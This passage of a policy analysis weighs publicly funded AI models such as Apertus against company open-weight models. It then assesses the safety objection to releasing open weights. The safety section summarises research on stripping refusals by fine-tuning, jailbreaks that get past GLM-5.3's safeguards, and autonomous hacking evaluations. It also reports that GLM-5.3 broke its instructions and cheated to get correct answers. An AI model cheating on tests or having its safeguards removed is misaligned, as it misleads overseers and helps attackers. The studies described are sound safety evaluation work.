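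Apertus 1.5 came out 19 months after Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, but does worse than it on 17 of the 19 tests that Xu and colleagues report. So on most of these tests Apertus is at least 19 months behind the companies' open models, more than four times the lag between those models and the best closed models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, gave Swissinfo a similar estimate, saying the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

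The 19-month figure understates the gap, because companies' best open-weight models are far larger than Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. Apertus trails both of these models, which are small enough to run on a single GPU. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one GPU is 23 index points below the top.

The Swiss team isn't trying to close this gap. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is a fair defence of Apertus, which also exists to train students and give researchers a model whose internals they can study. But it doesn't support proposals for a public model at the frontier, and there is no example of such a model.

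### Did Europe spread its computers too thinly?

One explanation for the gap is that Europe divides its public computing power among too many projects. The projects have certainly duplicated work. The *Apertus* report compares five European models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Apertus 8B, EuroLLM, Spain's Salamandra, Germany's Teuken and Italy's Minerva. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the five score between 31% and 61%, while Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%. Prelude is a sixth model of about the same size. Each team had to prepare data and pay for a training run, and many of the models cover the same languages.

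But pooling the computers would not have been enough. By the rule above, training Apertus 70B took about twelve times as much computing as Prelude. Switzerland had already concentrated its resources on one project, and the model still performed worse than smaller company models. According to the report, Apertus 70B also outperformed the 8B version by less than is usual in other model families, so the extra computing brought relatively little improvement.

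The Allen Institute trained OLMo 3 32B in about 1.4 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what it took to train the largest Apertus model. As base models, OLMo averages 67.5 on reasoning, mathematics and code, and Apertus 1.5 averages 58.3. Both are fully open, so openness can't explain the difference. Part of it comes from the Swiss team's decision to devote much of Apertus's training to languages other than English, and Apertus leads OLMo by 52.3 to 46.4 on multilingual tests. Apertus's stricter data rules may also have lowered its scores. The rest of the difference probably comes from OLMo's better choices of data and training methods, which a government can't get by combining supercomputers.

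Another objection is that Europe has too few chips to compete at the frontier, even if it pools them. Alps has 10,752 chips of the type used to train Apertus, and Jupiter, the EU's largest public supercomputer, has about 24,000. Coles and colleagues write that governments and cloud companies have announced single data centres with 100,000 chips. Alps and Jupiter together have about a third as many, and using all of them to train a model would require every other scientist to stop using the machines. Merging projects could save Europe from training the same small model six times, but to compete at the frontier it would also have to buy many more chips.

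### From published weights to a working service

Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it, since one team's computers may fetch the same files many times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred modified versions. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including its migration office's personal files, without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament.

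These users have a specific reason to want a model they can inspect or run on their own machines. Elsewhere, companies' open models dominate. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. But none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Public projects are supplying this information, which the market rarely does, although OLMo's nonprofit developer supplies it too.

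Most people will never run the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model themselves, but they can use it through the website of the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service launched on the same day as Apertus. The service has since added EuroLLM and Spain's Alia. It is the official host of Apertus outside Switzerland, and visitors can try the smaller Apertus model without logging in, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The service depends on computing power from partners, among which Public AI lists public centres in Germany and Australia as well as Intel and Amazon Web Services. It therefore still relies partly on company computers, as does OLMo, which ranks lower on the gradient of publicness for that reason.

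Hosting a model also gives its developers feedback that they don't get from downloads. *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (Netzwoche, 2026) reports that the Apertus team agreed in September 2026 to work with Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email. Proton's AI assistant will pass on feedback that users volunteer, which is one way to improve a public model without keeping a record of everyone's conversations.

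Current AI, a nonprofit launched at a summit in France in early 2025, wants to build a free "public option" for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that it had over $400 million in commitments by July 2026. France gave €100 million, less than a third of that total, and Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, as well as Google DeepMind and Salesforce, which sell the kind of AI it wants to provide an alternative to. Current AI had only just started spending in July, so it is evidence that people will fund public AI, but it is too early to tell whether the funding will produce results.

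SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, which reports on a survey of 1,494 developers run with Mozilla, suggests where public money might help. In May 2026, 79% of the developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of open-model users had put one into a live product, compared with 63% for closed models. Open-model users complained most often about computing costs, security, maintenance and the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

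SlashData concludes that open models need better tools and hosting more than they need better quality. Large companies put closed models into production much more often than small companies do (73% against 54%) but open models hardly more often (57% against 53%), which supports this conclusion. Part of the gap between open and closed models may exist because open models are free to download, so more people try one without planning a product. The survey also covers all open models, most of which perform much better than Apertus, so its results don't show that quality hardly matters for public developers.

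Liip, a Zurich software agency, has run into both problems. It has used Apertus since September 2025 in ZüriCityGPT, an assistant that answers questions about the city, and describes the experience in *Apertus after 8 months*. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that version 1.5 gives more useful answers but still strays from its sources more than commercial models do, and that the agency had not yet used Apertus in client work. When the assistant got Zurich's population wrong, Apertus caused only part of the error, because the search software had supplied an outdated source.

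## What safety tests of open models mean for the proposal

When a government publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people who want to do harm. Critics object that public AI could spread dangerous capabilities this way. Unlike most of the economic arguments, much of this objection can be tested by experiment. Companies build the most capable open-weight models, so nearly all the tests are of company models and apply only indirectly to public AI.

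### The proliferation objection

The objection has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.
2. Users can remove the safeguards that a developer trains into the model.
3. The model is capable enough to help someone cause severe harm.
4. Releasing it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

Few people dispute that releases are irreversible, a point the *International AI Safety Report* made in its 2025 and 2026 editions. The claim that safeguards can be removed is nearly as well established. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo protections that earlier researchers had designed to resist tampering. People mainly disagree about how capable a model is and how much its release adds.

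Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave an early statement of the objection in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that the risks of openly releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should then share those models in other ways, at least at first. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. If a search engine gives the same dangerous answer, the model adds little risk. They found that most earlier research had not made this comparison.

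### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. Other developers had mostly tested whether the released version of a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what it could do after someone altered it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained one version on biology and another on hacking puzzles.

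Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than the company's closed o3 model on one test and lower on the rest. o3 was below OpenAI's "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the altered model roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

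The hacking training barely helped. Neither version of gpt-oss could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints, nor could o3. In most failures, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

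OpenAI's researchers judged the marginal risk to be small, and the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisory group found the altered model below "High" in both fields. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its training data and tools may have been too limited to bring out the model's full ability. But it did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do.

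Wallace and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can add up. Suppose 15 developers release models one after another, each 5% more capable than the best one already available. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the last model is about twice as capable as the best one available before the first release. A government therefore needs to limit absolute capability as well as compare each model with others.

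### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Before training some of the models, they removed documents related to biological weapons. They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list, and in some versions then used a small language model to check which ones to keep. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering with both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

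The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using 300 million tokens of text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. A second protection, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text, helped prevent this. No combination of protections withstood both further training and supplied documents. The 10,000 steps of further training are not much in absolute terms, since each attack took two GPUs about 17 hours. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training data would be harder to get than computing power.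 The models were also small and weak, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about facts that are themselves fairly harmless.

OpenAI had tried milder filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets, and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores, so filtering probably has to be thorough to work. Filtering also looks less promising for hacking. If gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks and at using tools, then the same skills that make models better assistants will make them better hackers, and no developer would want to filter those skills out.

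A public laboratory that trains models from scratch could filter its training data, and if it published that data, outsiders could check the result. A programme like Singapore's, which adapts companies' models, would inherit whatever knowledge those models already contain. Filtering would also require an exception to full openness. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed, and a public laboratory would have to do the same.

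### Tests of the leading open models in 2026

Open models became much better at hacking after gpt-oss. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* the same month. Epoch AI examined the next version, GLM-5.3, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

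| Tester | Open model | Lag behind closed models in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The testers used different tasks, so the table doesn't show a clear trend after 2025. It does show that defenders have had roughly half a year from when a capability appears in closed models to when it appears in a model anyone can download.

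UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. One task was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected targets.

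GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, provides the most practical evidence of danger. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model could use published security fixes to work out attacks on six recent versions of Firefox before users received the updates. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing power.

Safeguards did little to prevent any of this. K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.2 never refused any of CAISI's ten tasks in developing attack software, although it did refuse most openly malicious requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. In *GLM-5.3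 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of Z.ai's previous model also found gaps in its safeguards.

The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Test scores also need careful interpretation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but that in separate tests the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers.

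Meanwhile, closed models have kept improving. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones, one could do the same by mid-2027.

### Applying the test to public models

The publicly funded models in the previous section add almost nothing to these risks. Apertus 1.5 scored 32% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a selection of GPQA questions in CAISI's tests. The conditions differed, since GLM-5.2 could reason at length before answering, but an attacker would have no reason to pick Apertus over GLM-5.2. Prelude 9B, the EU-funded base model, has no refusal training to remove, but that hardly matters while stronger models with weak safeguards are free to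 download.

Publishing the weights of a frontier public model would give everyone its hacking abilities perhaps four to seven months before they would otherwise get them, if companies kept releasing open-weight models at the recent pace. Defenders would lose the time they now have to prepare. The objection to public AI therefore gets stronger as the proposal succeeds in producing more capable models.

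The safety objection to a public open model would be even stronger if companies stopped releasing open models. Proponents expect a public model to have the most economic value in that case, because people would have no free alternative. But attackers would have no free alternative either, so the release would also add the most risk. Advocates therefore can't argue both that a public model is safe because company models are abundant and that it is necessary because those models might disappear.

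### Can public developers reduce the risk?

Supporters of openness reply that defenders and researchers benefit too. A hospital can use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending anything to a company, and some safety research, including some of AISI's, needs access to the weights. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of a full run of its simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro. But attackers pay the same low prices, and they need only one unpatched computer, while defenders have to update all of them. Much of the research benefit also doesn't require a frontier model. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used models far too weak to raise safety concerns.

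Tan and colleagues concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers and underfunded teams can't keep paying for safety work. They suggest that governments make access for auditors a condition of funding and keep the organisations that supply the computers separate from those being evaluated. This is a good idea if auditors test models before release and can block the release, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is out, even if a later audit finds it dangerous.

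Staged release means giving trusted people access to a model first and publishing its weights later. Anthropic did the first half in April 2026, when it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a public laboratory that waited six months to publish its weights would gain little safety if most flaws were still unfixed by then.

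It could instead wait until an equally capable open-weight model existed. The marginal risk would then be very small, but the public would already have a free alternative.

The most cautious option is a public service that never publishes its weights. The agency running it could monitor use, ban attackers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The compromises differ mainly in what they give up:

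| | Immediate open release | Staged release | Hosted service with closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency stop misuse? | No | Until it publishes the weights | Largely |
| Who can study the weights? | Anyone | Selected testers, then anyone | People the agency admits |
| Can people run it privately? | Yes | After the delay | No |
| Does it survive a budget cut? | Yes, as downloaded copies | Only if the cut comes after release | No |

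A hosted service could still pass the Public AI Network's test of access, but it would lack the openness that Sieker and colleagues require, and users would have to trust the agency with their conversations. It would also be much less permanent, because a future government could close it or raise its price, as proponents fear companies will do, and users would have no copy of the model to use instead. A law guaranteeing the service's funding would help, though a later legislature could repeal it.

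An agency could decide separately for each model whether to release the weights. It could publish those of models well below the open frontier, where the added risk is tiny, and keep a more capable model behind a hosted service until tests showed that release was safe. This would preserve most of what existing public projects do, but it would rule out a frontier model that is open from its first day.

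### More developers, more caution?

If many countries built their own models, they might race each other. A contest like South Korea's rewards companies for catching up quickly with foreign models. More developers also mean more chances for a mistake. If ten laboratories each had a 3% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one such release would be about 26%. Because a release cannot be undone, everyone's risk would depend on the least careful laboratory.

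But national laboratories could also train testers who don't work for the companies selling the models. AISI's work shows that governments can develop this expertise, and its collaboration with EleutherAI produced a safety method that any developer can use. AISI did this without building a frontier model, which suggests that countries can gain much of the expertise without joining a race. And today's small public projects are too far behind to put pressure on leading companies.

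A government that funds a frontier model would also have a conflict of interest when testing it. A ministry that promised voters a national champion might be reluctant to let its own safety institute delay the release. The separation that Tan and colleagues recommend would matter more here than for private models, where the state has less to lose from a bad result.

### US policy since August 2026

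In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced AI models before release. The version the White House showed companies on 4 August left out open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, though open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

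It makes sense to exempt weak models from testing, but not to exempt models because they are open. A company can withdraw or repair a closed model after a problem appears, but testing before release is the only chance to stop an open one. The White House may have reached a similar view. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models that reach the frontier in its testing. A week later, the administration's list of 15 technologies critical to national security omitted open-weight AI, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

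Officials were also debating what to do about Chinese models. In July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, described options short of a ban, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings. By late August, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models over the objections of Nvidia and other companies, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not added any Chinese developers to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for allegedly training their models on the outputs of American ones.

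CBS News reported that the testing framework was still secret on 10 September. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The policy therefore remained unsettled going into December, and without a published text, outsiders could not confirm whether the reported plan to include frontier-level open models had taken effect.

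A ban on Chinese models would do little to stop attackers, who could keep the weights they had already downloaded or work from another country. It would mainly affect law-abiding American users, who would lose many of the best free models. That would strengthen the economic case for an American public model and put more pressure on the government to release one quickly.
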